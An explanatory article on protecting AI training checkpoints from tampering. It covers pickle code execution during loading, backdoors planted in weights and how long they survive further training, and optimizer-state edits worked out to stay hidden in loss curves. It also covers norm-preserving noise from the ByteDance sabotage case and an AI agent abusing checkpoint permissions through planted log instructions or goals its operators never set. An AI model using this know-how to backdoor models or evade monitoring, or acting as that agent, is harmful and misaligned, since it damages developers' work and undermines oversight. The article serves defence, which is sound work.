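# Protecting training checkpoints from tampering: asynchronous writes, object storage and copies in peer memory

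## What a checkpoint contains and who can change it

Training a large AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, over weeks or months on hundreds or thousands of GPUs. A checkpoint is a saved copy of everything the run needs to continue from a given step: the weights, some running averages that the training algorithm keeps, and a few counters and settings. Restarting from a checkpoint is called a resume. Engineers save checkpoints mainly in case hardware fails, so the usual safeguards deal with a crash halfway through a save but do much less about someone editing the saved files afterwards. Because a resumed run loads its weights from those files, anyone who can edit them can change the model without touching the training data or code.

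### Why long runs save their state

In most large training runs, the GPUs work in lockstep, so one dead GPU stops all of them. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) estimate that a cluster of that size at Meta has a failure every 18 minutes and takes up to 10 minutes to recover. Smaller clusters fail less often. In *From Detection to Recovery*, the infrastructure company Lablup (2026) counted 23 abnormal terminations in 1,294 hours of training on a 504-GPU cluster, about one every 56 hours. The cluster saved 523 checkpoints in 55 days, and each termination lost an average of 0.98 hours of work.

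Under the standard Young/Daly model, if a save takes δ seconds of training time and failures occur every M seconds on average, saving every T = √(2δM) seconds loses the least training time. Lablup estimated δ at 18 seconds and M at 56.2 hours, which gives an interval of about 45 minutes, but the run saved every 2.23 hours for most of its length. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) reports that DeepSeek saved every 5 minutes. The interval is also roughly how long a defender has to check one checkpoint before the next arrives.

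Engineers also go back to old checkpoints on purpose. When the training error suddenly jumps, rolling back and adjusting the run is often the most workable remedy, according to Maurya, Rafique and colleagues (2026) in *DataStates-LLM*. A malicious rollback can therefore pass for a routine one.

### The parts and their sizes

*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) lists the contents of a checkpoint from the Allen Institute for AI's training software. The model has 166.7 billion parameters (weights).

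| Part | Size in GiB | What the resumed run needs it for |
|---|---|---|
| Main weights, 4 bytes each | 621.10 | The model itself |
| First moment, 4 bytes per weight | 621.10 | Running average of each weight's recent gradients, the signals that say which way to adjust it |
| Second moment, 4 bytes per weight | 621.10 | Running average of the squared gradients, which scales the size of each adjustment |
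| Optimizer bookkeeping | under 0.04 | Step counters, recent losses and gradient sizes |
| Trainer metadata | under 0.04 | Step and token counts, position in the data, random-number state, configuration |

The two moments make up most of the optimizer state, and here they take twice the space of the weights. A run needs them but can lose them unnoticed. KempnerForge is the training code of the Kempner Institute, an AI research institute at Harvard. Its documentation, *DCP model + optimizer*, warns that loading through the wrong function drops the saved moments without an error, so they restart from zero.

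Estimates of checkpoint size vary with what a run saves. Tao and colleagues' table comes to 12 bytes per parameter. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, counts 10 because it assumes 2-byte weights. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) gives 980 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model, or 14 bytes per parameter. A common planning figure is 16, which is what a typical run holds in memory per parameter: 2 bytes for a working copy of the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for the main weight and 8 for the moments.

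At 16 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of a model with 405 billion parameters takes up 6.48 TB. If 1,024 training processes share the saving equally, each writes about 6.33 GB. The 16-byte assumption is cautious, since at 12 bytes per parameter the checkpoint would take up 4.86 TB. Meta trained a model of this size on up to 16,000 GPUs, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a saved state of between 1 MB and 4 GB per GPU.

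The small parts of a checkpoint need as much protection as the large ones. In KempnerForge, one process writes a single file that holds the step count, the learning-rate schedule (how large the adjustments should be at each stage) and the state of four random-number generators. According to the Kempner Institute's *Train state*, a run resumed with all of it restored follows the same loss curve, step for step, as one that never stopped. Saving the position in the data is optional in KempnerForge, and the standard training script leaves it out, so a resumed run may repeat a few batches. Meta's system saves that position at every step because its engineers want the run to use each batch exactly once.

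### Shards, manifest and latest pointer

A large run spreads its state over many GPUs, and each writer (a training process that saves part of that state) stores only its own part, called a shard. KempnerForge puts the shards of one checkpoint in a directory named after the step, such as step_2000, together with the small state file and an index. For each block of weights, the index lists the shards that hold pieces of it, and each piece comes with its coordinates within the block. This lets a run that saved on 16 GPUs resume on 64, as in the example in the Kempner Institute's *Resharding*.

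The index also shows that the checkpoint is complete. PyTorch, the software library KempnerForge is built on, writes the index last, after every shard is safely stored, so its presence serves as the commit marker. For security purposes, a manifest is a similar list that also records each shard's size and digest (explained below).

A restarting job reads the latest pointer, stored next to the step directories, to find what to load. In KempnerForge, the pointer is a symbolic link, a file that only names another file or directory. NVIDIA's *Checkpointing in NeMo AutoModel* describes the same mechanism under the name LATEST. KempnerForge replaces the link in a single operation after the save has finished, so a crash leaves either the old link or the new one.

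Large runs usually train many identical copies of the model in parallel but save only one. In AWS's example, a 100-billion-parameter model on 4,000 accelerators, the cluster writes 1 TB at each save but reads 125 TB when it resumes, because 125 copies load the same data. An altered shard would reach all 125 copies, so comparing them with one another would not reveal the change.

### Where the copies sit

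Each shard is first copied to a staging buffer, a region of memory or local disk on the training machine, where it stays while training continues. PyTorch signals separately when this local copy is complete and when the upload is complete. Between the two signals, the buffer holds data that storage does not yet have in full. Most machines on Lablup's cluster reserved about 48 GB of memory for this buffer and reused it at every save.

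From there the shard may go to a parallel file system such as Lustre, which spreads files over many servers and appears as an ordinary directory on every training machine. It may instead go to an object store such as Amazon S3, which stores whole objects by name and is accessed through web requests, so access depends on credentials and hardly at all on the caller's location.

Some systems also keep a copy in the memory of another training machine. In Salpekar and colleagues' design, a healthy machine copies its state into ordinary CPU memory, and the recovering machine fetches it from there over HTTP. The run writes to persistent storage only every 100 steps, or about every half hour. AWS similarly suggests a local save every 5 minutes, an intermediate save every 30 minutes, and a save to durable storage every few hours. With such a schedule, the newest copy is usually on the training machines.

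### The resume, step by step

The details differ between systems. In KempnerForge, with the surrounding steps filled in from other systems, a resume goes like this:

1. The cluster detects the failure, replaces the broken machine and restarts the processes, which first have to reconnect to one another. Loading waits for the network, as *FFTrainer* (2025) points out.
2. The job follows the latest pointer. If the link is missing or leads nowhere, the job takes the directory with the highest step number.
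3. It looks for the index. If there is none, a crash probably interrupted the save, and the job falls back to the newest complete checkpoint.
4. Each process sets up empty weights and moments of the right shape, reads the index, and fills them from whichever shards hold the matching pieces.
5. One process reads the small state file and sends its contents to all the others.
6. Software that trains at lower precision, such as Olmo-core, rebuilds its working copy from the main weights during loading. Training then continues.

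Steps 2 and 3 protect against accidents. The code that picks the directory does not verify its contents, as the Kempner Institute's *Auto-resume* states, and relies on the loader to report a truncated save. A complete shard with different numbers would load like any other. Changing the pointer is even easier. The documented way to rewind a run by hand is to delete the link and create a new one, which anyone who can write to the directory can do.

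Often nobody is watching when a failed job restarts. Lablup's cluster restarted failed jobs automatically, with a median of 11 minutes between attempts. Loading then took 33 minutes on average.

### Digests and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short value called a digest, which is 32 bytes long for SHA-256. The same data always give the same digest, while changing a single bit gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 digest. An engineer can therefore check whether a shard has changed by recording its digest when saving it and comparing that with a digest computed before resuming training. This check won't detect tampering if the attacker could also replace the recorded digest.

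Signatures address that problem. The signer uses a private key to compute a short value from the data, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key approved exactly those bytes. Only the manifest needs to be signed. In the 405-billion-parameter example, the 1,024 digests take up 32 KiB, and one signature over them covers all 6.48 TB. A signature alone does not stop a rollback, because last week's checkpoint still has a valid signature. It also does not reveal changes made to a shard before the software computes its digest, because the signature will be valid for the altered data.

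### Who can make the change

Security studies often rank attackers by skill and resources, as RAND's report on securing model weights, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, does. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a co-author's company, describes a range from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. That work is about theft. For tampering, sorting attackers by their access is more useful, because access determines which copies they can reach and which protections will stop them. An attacker with write permission to a shard can overwrite it, regardless of skill or resources.

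The intern may not need to break into anything, because research groups often share accounts or keep checkpoints in a directory that everyone can write to. KempnerForge's small state file uses Python's pickle format, which can run code when loaded. According to a comment in the Kempner Institute's *Source code for kempnerforge.checkpoint.manager*, anyone who can write to another user's checkpoint directory can therefore run code inside that user's next resume. The loader refuses a state file that belongs to a different user and logs a warning if others can write to it. Neither measure helps when the attacker uses the same account, as the comment acknowledges.

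An attacker with stolen cloud credentials can act from anywhere. Depending on what the credentials permit, the attacker can overwrite or delete shards in the object store or move the latest pointer, but can't reach staging buffers or peer memory unless the credentials also give access to the training machines.

A compromised training machine is harder to defend against because it can alter its shards before any software hashes them. A machine with eight writers handles about 50.6 GB of the 6.48 TB checkpoint, less than 1 percent. If it can also write to the whole checkpoint directory on the parallel file system, the rest is exposed too. The machine can also send altered state to a neighbour recovering from a failure.

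Storage administrators and the cloud provider's staff may be able to bypass the permissions that restrict everyone else, and some can also edit the access logs. They normally do not have the private signing key if the customer keeps it somewhere they do not control.

An AI agent with write access belongs on the list because of its permissions, whatever its intentions. An agent that looks after a training run may have to read logs, choose a checkpoint and delete old ones, so from the first day it can change the pointer to the latest checkpoint and delete checkpoints. It could misuse these permissions by mistake, by following instructions that somebody hid in a log file, or in pursuit of a goal that its operators did not give it. The damage to the checkpoint can be identical in all of these cases.

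### What the attacker wants

An attacker's simplest aim is to destroy work, which only requires deleting or scrambling files. The victim finds out at the next resume at the latest. The loss depends on how many copies exist and whether the attacker can reach them all. KempnerForge keeps three checkpoints by default, so the attacker has three directories to remove. Digests would reveal the damage but could not restore the data.

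Degrading the work unnoticed takes more care, because the altered checkpoint has to load without errors and the training curves have to stay believable. Hardware faults can help hide the tampering, since engineers who find strange values in a checkpoint have good reason to suspect a GPU first. On a job with about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues counted 37 interruptions from numerical errors and silent data corruption, in which a chip produces wrong values without reporting an error. They traced these to seven machines, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

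The hardest aim for an attacker is to plant hidden behaviour, so that the finished model acts normally except in circumstances the attacker has chosen. The attacker has to work out which weights to change and by how much, and the change has to survive the training that follows. Automatic clean-up can then delete the clean copies. If a run keeps three checkpoints and resumes from the newest one after it has been altered, the clean-up will have deleted both unaltered checkpoints after two more saves, which takes about four and a half hours at Lablup's usual interval.

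## What an altered checkpoint does to the resumed run

Some alterations take effect while the checkpoint is loading, because opening a file in certain formats can run code on the machine. The rest take effect at the first training step, when the run starts computing with the altered values. The part of the checkpoint the attacker changed determines how much harm follows and whether anyone notices.

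### Code that runs during loading

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving almost any object to a file. The security company Palo Alto Networks explains that a pickle file contains a small program that can rebuild the object, and that loading the file runs this program. The program can call ordinary Python functions, including ones that start other software or open network connections. A pickle that makes such calls is still valid, and its code runs before the loader returns anything an engineer could inspect.

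That code has all the permissions of the training job. It could copy the job's storage credentials, change the weights after they have loaded, or alter every later checkpoint before any software computes a digest. A digest check therefore has to finish before any process tries to load the file.

In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) scanned more than 705,000 models from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and found 91 malicious ones, about 1 in 7,700. They also compared 15 file formats. Pickle and its close relatives can all run code when loaded, some TensorFlow and Keras formats can in certain cases, and formats that store only weights have no known way to do so.

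PyTorch checkpoint files contain pickles. PyTorch's restricted loading mode, now the default, loads weights and blocks calls to any function outside an allow list. Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, stores only arrays of numbers and one JSON object (structured text) for metadata, so its files contain no program.

The restricted mode has also had flaws. OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a way to run code with the restriction switched on. In PyTorch versions before 2.10.0, a crafted checkpoint could also corrupt memory in the restricted loader and possibly run code, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database.

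Resume code deserves particular suspicion because developers often use pickle to save the assorted Python objects in a checkpoint's small files. The Trainer in Hugging Face's Transformers library loaded saved random-number state without enabling the restricted mode, so a malicious file in place of that state could run code on PyTorch versions before 2.6, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-1839 Detail* (2026). Transformers 5.0.0rc3 fixed the flaw.

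Similar problems turned up elsewhere in 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-24150* (2026) covers code execution through checkpoint loading in Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's library for training very large models, in all versions before 0.15.3. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026), published in July, covers a flaw in a library of image models. A researcher reported the flaw in February, and version 1.0.26 fixed it.

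A safetensors file can still be unsafe to load, because the program that reads it may misuse the metadata. Palo Alto Networks found this flaw in NVIDIA's NeMo and in two libraries that worked only with safetensors. All three passed settings from the model's metadata to a helper function meant to create parts of the model, but the helper would call any function the metadata named. NVIDIA's fix, in NeMo 2.3.2, looks up what each name refers to and checks it against a list of expected classes and modules. The helper's developers instead added a list of forbidden names, which Palo Alto Networks found trivial to evade.

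### Changed weights

An attacker who changes only the numbers in a checkpoint doesn't need a flaw in the code that loads it. The next section covers the ByteDance case, which centres on altered weights on shared storage. Researchers call hidden behaviour planted in a model a backdoor, and the part of the input that activates it a trigger.

In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters, by changing 0.019 percent of them. The model has an unusual memory component that uses short sequences of input text to look up learned values in a large table. A small set of other weights controls how those values affect the rest of the computation. The team trained only these control weights, which sit in six tensors (blocks of numbers).

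The trigger weakened the model's refusal of harmful requests. On 115 test requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, the altered model complied 47.8 percent of the time when the trigger was present and 0.9 percent when it was absent. On 50 requests from another collection, AdvBench, the rates were 64.0 percent and zero. The unaltered model never complied more than 3.5 percent of the time. An altered model also answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, against 87 for the original, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

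In a much smaller model built for the study, the backdoor worked on 96.6 percent of triggered inputs and misfired on 0.1 percent of the others. Closing the memory component's gates at the trigger cut the success rate to 0.32 percent, which confirms that the behaviour came from the changed component.

The altered Qwen file had the same metadata, tensor names and shapes as the original, so a check of those alone would have passed it. Fogel and colleagues therefore built a verifier based on a signed manifest. It checks the publisher's signature, recomputes the digests and rejects any missing, extra or modified file. It accepted the original checkpoint and rejected the altered one, flagging exactly the six changed tensors. A verifier that covered only the big lookup table would have found nothing wrong. The full verifier doesn't protect against someone signing a checkpoint that is already malicious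 or changing the weights after the check.

### Whether planted behaviour survives more training

Fogel and colleagues tested whether the backdoor survived saving and reloading. A resumed run is a harsher test, because training keeps changing every weight, possibly for weeks.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to a resume, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They restored the halfway checkpoint of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, along with its optimizer state, and continued the original pretraining. First they mixed in documents that taught the model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Once that worked almost every time, they trained on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The behaviour faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. The result is a rough guide to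 what would happen after someone edited the weights, because the team planted the behaviour through data and 1,700 steps is only a little over 2 percent of the training that remained.

Other studies take a finished model and train it further, which is called fine-tuning. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in models that fix software. When the trigger appeared in a code comment, the model would try to send secret credentials to an attacker. They used two versions of the backdoor, an ordinary one and one with extra preparation to make it last. They then trained the models on 3,000 batches of clean examples, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving tasks. Before this training, the ordinary backdoor had worked on all 100 triggered test inputs.

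| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary backdoor, after clean examples | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Prepared backdoor, after clean examples | Prepared backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Clean examples accounted for nearly all of the drop in the backdoor's success rate, and reinforcement learning barely lowered it further. A 7 percent success rate is still serious if an attacker can try the trigger many times. The attacker in this study also had no access to the developer's training data, so keeping the data secret would not have prevented the result.

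Researchers partly understand why some backdoors last. Each training step moves the weights along a gradient. Ordinary training weakens a backdoor if its gradient points away from the one that would strengthen the backdoor, and helps maintain it if the two point in similar directions. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, measured this alignment with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. At a similarity of 0.20, a backdoor's success rate fell from 100 to 70 percent after fine-tuning, while at 0.60 it stayed at 100 percent. Over several rounds, standard backdoors lost 50 to 70 percent of their effect, while the team's own design kept more than 99 percent.

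Direct edits to the weights also vary in how well they survive further training. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited facts stored in language models and then fine-tuned the models, in 254 configurations. With 1,000 edits to GPT-J, fine-tuning all the weights lowered one editing method's success rate from 99.10 to 98.74 percent. With the same number of edits to Llama 2, a lighter kind of fine-tuning lowered another method's rate from 93.23 to 50.45 percent. None of these edits involved a trigger, but the same editing methods can plant backdoors.

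Model size may matter too. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) put malicious documents into 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, then trained the models further on clean data to operate a computer's command line. For one type of trigger, at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command for 13.1 percent of test requests with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, 51.9 percent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 percent at 4 billion. This backdoor had been present throughout pretraining, so one added by an overnight edit to a single checkpoint might be less persistent.

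The last checkpoints are probably the most attractive targets for attackers, because little pretraining remains to weaken a planted change. An attacker who keeps write access can also repeat the change when the run resumes again. More clean training is therefore a poor substitute for restoring an unaltered checkpoint.

### Searching the weights for a backdoor

Some detectors try to recognise a backdoored model from its weights alone, without sample inputs or the original file for comparison. They would suit a defender who has a suspicious checkpoint and no trustworthy digest. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) tested such methods on more than 30,000 models and found that existing ones fail on most pre-trained models. The paper introduces a better detector, based on how quickly a search for the backdoor converges, but still describes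 the problem as unsolved.

In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues altered image-recognition models so that a backdoor became active only after the victim fine-tuned them. The trigger worked less than 1 percent of the time before fine-tuning and, in the main tests, more than 99 percent of the time afterwards. All seven current detectors they tried, including one that needs no data, failed to flag the altered models, although all seven had caught two older attacks. These detectors look for a backdoor that already works, and this one was not yet active. Nobody has shown that the attack works on a language model in the middle of pretraining, but a resumed run does supply the further training it relies on.

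Comparing digests, as BadEngram's verifier does, doesn't require knowing what a backdoor looks like. But the reference digest has to come from the save itself, because training changes almost every weight between checkpoints. Comparing today's file with yesterday's would show differences everywhere, and six altered tensors would not stand out.

### Changed optimizer state

An attacker can also leave the weights alone and let the training algorithm damage them. Most large language models train with Adam or a close variant of it. For each weight w, Adam keeps the two running averages described in the first section, the first moment m and the second moment v. At every step it takes the new gradient g and computes:

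- m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
- v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
- w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

η is the learning rate, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The decays β₁ and β₂ set how slowly old gradients fade from the averages. Adam also makes a correction for the first steps of a run.

If an attacker divides every v by 100, the first step after resuming is about 4.1 times its normal size, assuming g² is at its usual average and β₂ is 0.95, a common choice for large language models. Adam mixes the new gradient into v before dividing by its square root, so v goes from 0.01 of its normal value to 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.0595, and the step is multiplied by 1/√0.0595. The step grows by the full factor of √100 = 10 only for weights whose new gradient is close to zero.

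After k steps, v has recovered to a fraction 1 − 0.99β₂ᵏ of its normal value. The table shows this recovery for a typical weight, along with the step size when β₂ is 0.999, PyTorch's default.

| Steps since the resume | v relative to normal, decay 0.95 | Step size relative to normal, decay 0.95 | Step size relative to normal, decay 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 4.1 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 2.1 | 8.2 |
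| 10 | 0.41 | 1.6 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 1.2 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 3.1 |

At a decay of 0.95, most of the missing average has refilled within about 20 steps. By then the weights have moved as far as about 36 normal steps would take them, assuming the gradients stay as they were, and Adam has no mechanism for undoing the extra movement. If the run saves again after 100 steps, the new checkpoint contains displaced weights beside a second moment that looks normal, so an engineer who investigates later may find no trace of the cause. Gradient clipping, a common safeguard that caps the size of g, does not limit these steps, because the enlargement comes from the division afterwards.

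Multiplying v by 100 instead shrinks the first step to about a tenth of its normal size. After 20 steps at a decay of 0.95, the step size is still only a sixth of normal. This wastes some training time, but the weights stay close to where they were.

The first moment gives an attacker more control because it sets the direction of the step. At its usual decay of 0.9, a tenth of an altered first moment remains after 22 steps, and during those steps it pushes the weights in the direction the attacker chose. A digest check that covered only the weights would pass such a checkpoint, and the altered moment would change the weights within a few minutes of the run resuming.

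Crude changes to the moments can be detected mathematically, because Adam computes both averages, m and v, from the same gradients, which limits how large m can be relative to √v. With decays of 0.9 and 0.95 throughout the run, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the size of m stays below about 1.17 times √v for every weight. Dividing v by 100 makes the ratio of m to √v 10 times larger, which would push more than half of the weights over the limit if the gradients are mostly noise. A more patient attacker could stay within the limit by making smaller changes.

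### Changed step count, random state or data position

Adam uses the step count, t, to correct its running averages of the gradient, m, and the squared gradient, v, early in training. It divides m by 1 − β₁ᵗ and v by 1 − β₂ᵗ. Late in a run, both divisors are almost 1. If someone resets t so that the next step counts as the first, the divisors become 0.1 and 0.05 (with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95), and that step is √0.05 / 0.1, or about 2.2, times as large as it should be. The error fades within about ten steps.

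A false step count in the learning-rate schedule has a much longer effect, because the schedule continues from the wrong place for the rest of the run. If the schedule falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak, the learning rate at 90 percent of the run should be about 12 percent of the peak. Setting the count back to the halfway mark at that point would raise the rate to 55 percent of the peak, 4.5 times what it should be. A count set too far forward makes the learning rate too low and ends training early.

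Altering the random-number state has the least effect on the model. The state determines, for example, which connections the training code temporarily switches off to prevent overfitting, and one random sequence normally works as well as another. Engineers mainly lose the ability to replay the same steps exactly. If the state also controls data shuffling, an attacker gains some influence over the order of the training data. The file that holds the state may still be dangerous for a separate reason, which the Trainer flaw illustrates.

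An attacker might move the data position forward so that the run skips documents meant to teach safe behaviour, or back so that it repeats a stretch containing planted documents. Souly and colleagues found that the number of malicious documents mattered far more than their share of the data. In models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor, but 100 were not. Repeating a stretch of data could in principle push a run past such a threshold, although rereading a document may have less effect than reading a new one.

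These small values should agree with one another. If the batch size is fixed, for example, the step count determines the token count, so a mismatch would expose a careless edit. This check misses a rollback, because the older checkpoint is authentic and its values are consistent. Rollbacks require the protections discussed with signing.

### What shows in the loss curve

Engineers watch the training loss, which measures the model's prediction error, and many would expect tampering to show up there. The table gives the likely loss pattern for each change. The entries for the optimizer state, step count and data position come from the arithmetic above, not from experiments.

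| Change | Likely loss curve after the resume | Innocent cause of a similar curve |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled or zeroed weights | Immediate jump | Hardware fault or damaged file |
| Backdoor in a small share of the weights | No visible change | A normal resume |
| All second moments divided by 100 | Spike in the first steps, then at least partial recovery | An ordinary loss spike |
| All second moments multiplied by 100 | Nearly flat for several dozen steps | Learning rate set too low |
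| Schedule set back | Rise that persists | Wrong schedule settings |
| Schedule set forward | Faster fall at first, then slow progress | A planned cut in the learning rate |
| Different random state | Ordinary noise | A normal resume without saved random state |
| Data position moved back | Slight dip, or nothing | Batches repeated after a crash |
| Data position moved forward | Usually nothing | A normal resume |

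Backdoors are the most worrying effect, because standard tests may miss them too. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on general benchmarks after pretraining, against 58.3 percent for the clean one. A small change to the optimizer state can be just as hard to detect. If it affects one weight in a million, it may never show up in the average loss.

Losses logged before the failure provide an unusually good check on a resumed run. The run has usually trained past the checkpoint before it fails, so the logs already hold the loss for the steps it will repeat. If the software has restored the random state and data position, a gap between the old and new losses in the first few steps is a reason to stop. An altered second moment or schedule would probably produce such a gap, but a dormant backdoor would not.

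## The ByteDance case: altered weights on shared storage

In 2024, ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, dismissed an intern for interfering with model training. In October 2026, former colleagues accused him of much more, including altering a model that one of their projects loaded from shared storage. Teams keep checkpoints on the same kind of storage, where someone with write access could alter them in the same way, although the model in this case was not a checkpoint. ByteDance, the former intern and his former colleagues describe the events differently, and most of the technical detail comes from the colleagues alone.

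### ByteDance's statements and the lawsuit

ByteDance commented publicly in October 2024, after messages about the incident had spread on WeChat. According to Wu, a reporter for the news site TechNode, the company said that an intern in its commercialisation technology team had maliciously interfered with model training that summer and that it had dismissed him in August. It also said that its commercial projects and online services were not affected, and that rumours of 8,000 affected GPUs and millions of dollars in losses were exaggerated. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) still gave the damage as $10 million in its headline.

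Wang and Jin reported for the Shanghai news site Shine that ByteDance, in an internal notice of 5 November, accused the intern of tampering with code in June and July because he was unhappy with resource allocation. In the reported wording of the statement and the notice, ByteDance mentions interference and changed code, but not altered weights.

ByteDance then sued him in Beijing for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). The company alleged a tort, a wrongful act that causes harm, but the first-instance court found a breach of contract. It ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and forfeit his wages. Bloomberg reviewed the ruling, according to 虎嗅's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business site. ByteDance's appeal was pending in mid-October 2026.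 The text of the judgment was not public then, so outsiders could not tell which acts the court considered proven.

### What the former intern admits and denies

The former intern gave his version in a podcast released on 12 October 2026. 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), which compares the competing accounts, reports that he admitted stopping or freezing another intern's training jobs. He had GPT write a program for this and ran it manually about five times in roughly ten days. He said the other intern had been taking colleagues' GPUs and shutting down their jobs, and that complaints to the team leader had changed nothing. He now says his response was wrong.

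He rejects the word "poisoning", denies that he wanted the GPUs for himself and says he never touched anyone else's experiments. He also denies blaming another person when the case first became public. If his account is complete, nobody altered any stored weights, so a digest check would have found no changes.

### What former colleagues allege

Within a day of the podcast, a long written reply appeared online with the names of five former colleagues. 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) checked three of the named witnesses and found that two were joint first authors on Goku, ByteDance's video-generation project. These two therefore probably saw the failures themselves, but their authorship does not confirm who caused the failures. Neither ByteDance nor the former intern had responded to the new allegations when the outlet published its article on 13 October.

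The colleagues say the sabotage lasted from March to the end of July 2024. They say it first affected LlamaGen, an image-generation project with fewer than 100 GPUs, and then Goku. Goku's training at first stopped every day or two, and later could hardly run for two or three hours. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching it around the clock. According to the colleagues, the intern attended the debugging meetings and changed his code based on what the team planned to examine next.

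On 30 July, a team member found altered PyTorch code on one of the training machines. The machine's login records showed only its owner and the intern, who said he had wanted to study the code. The next day, another colleague found suspicious scripts in the intern's personal directory.

Z Finance's *双面田柯宇* (2026), the most detailed technical account, points out that the alleged scripts don't fit the intern's stated motive. Stopping a job frees its GPUs for other people, but the scripts would have kept hundreds of GPUs busy with useless work. The outlet also warns that its timeline relies mainly on the accusers' material.

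The alleged change to stored weights dates from March, so it falls outside the period covered by ByteDance's notice. The evidence is the colleagues' testimony and a code excerpt that they say the intern submitted to the company's internal code repository. Outsiders cannot check where the excerpt came from.

### How noise can keep its usual statistics

LlamaGen used flan-t5-xxl, a published language model, as its text encoder, which turns a caption into lists of numbers that the image model can use. According to 虎嗅, members of the group could read and write one another's files on the shared storage, so they didn't have to store and compute several terabytes of data twice. ByteDance's security team watched for outside intruders and leaks, but nobody monitored whether one colleague was spoiling another's experiment.

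The code in the colleagues' statement adds random noise to a tensor and then rescales the result to its original norm, the square root of the sum of all squared values. If W is the original tensor and N the noise, the altered tensor is:

W′ = (W + N) · ‖W‖ / ‖W + N‖

W′ has exactly the same norm as W, however strong the noise, so a monitor that plots the norm would not show the change. In a tensor with millions of values, random noise is almost perpendicular to W, so adding noise with the same norm as W gives a sum with about √2 times that norm. Scaling the sum back to the original norm leaves a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with W, and noise makes up half of the squared norm. If the noise has three times the norm of W, the similarity drops to 0.32 and noise makes up 90 percent of the squared norm.

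Z Finance reports that the mean and variance looked normal too. That is plausible for values that average close to zero, because their variance depends almost entirely on the norm. Adding more statistics to the monitor would not solve the problem, because shuffling the numbers within a tensor would make it useless while preserving its mean, variance, norm and entire histogram. A digest would change in both cases.

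### Weights or cached outputs

Reports differ on what the noise was added to. 字母榜 describes altered encoder weights, and 快科技's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026) places them in a shared directory. Z Finance describes altered outputs. It reports that the team had run the encoder over the captions in advance and stored the results on a shared server, so that training could read them without running the encoder again.

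虎嗅's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two versions. It reports that the code changed the weights and that LlamaGen used encoder outputs supplied by the intern. An encoder with noisy weights would have produced noisy outputs, so both sets of files could have been bad.

The team could have checked the encoder weights against the public original, but to check cached outputs it would have needed a digest recorded when it first stored them. If someone had computed the outputs with an altered encoder, the digest would still match, because the data were already wrong when the digest was recorded. The team could then have found the problem by running a few captions through a trusted copy of the encoder and comparing the results with the cached outputs, allowing for small rounding differences.

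### Why the team suspected the file system

According to Z Finance, LlamaGen's images degenerated into patches of colour and noise without any error message. FID, a standard measure of image quality on which lower is better, rose above 80. The project's lead spent weeks adjusting the optimizer and the learning rate, and examined storage throughput and the integrity of the tensor files. Because the whole group used the same storage, he came to suspect that the file system was losing data during reads. The files would have passed a check that they were complete and had the right shapes.

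He eventually cleared the local cache, downloaded the original weights from Hugging Face, bypassing the shared disk, and locked the permissions on the new copy. Training then recovered. If the run had been reading cached outputs, he must also have recomputed them, since replacing the weights would not have repaired those files.

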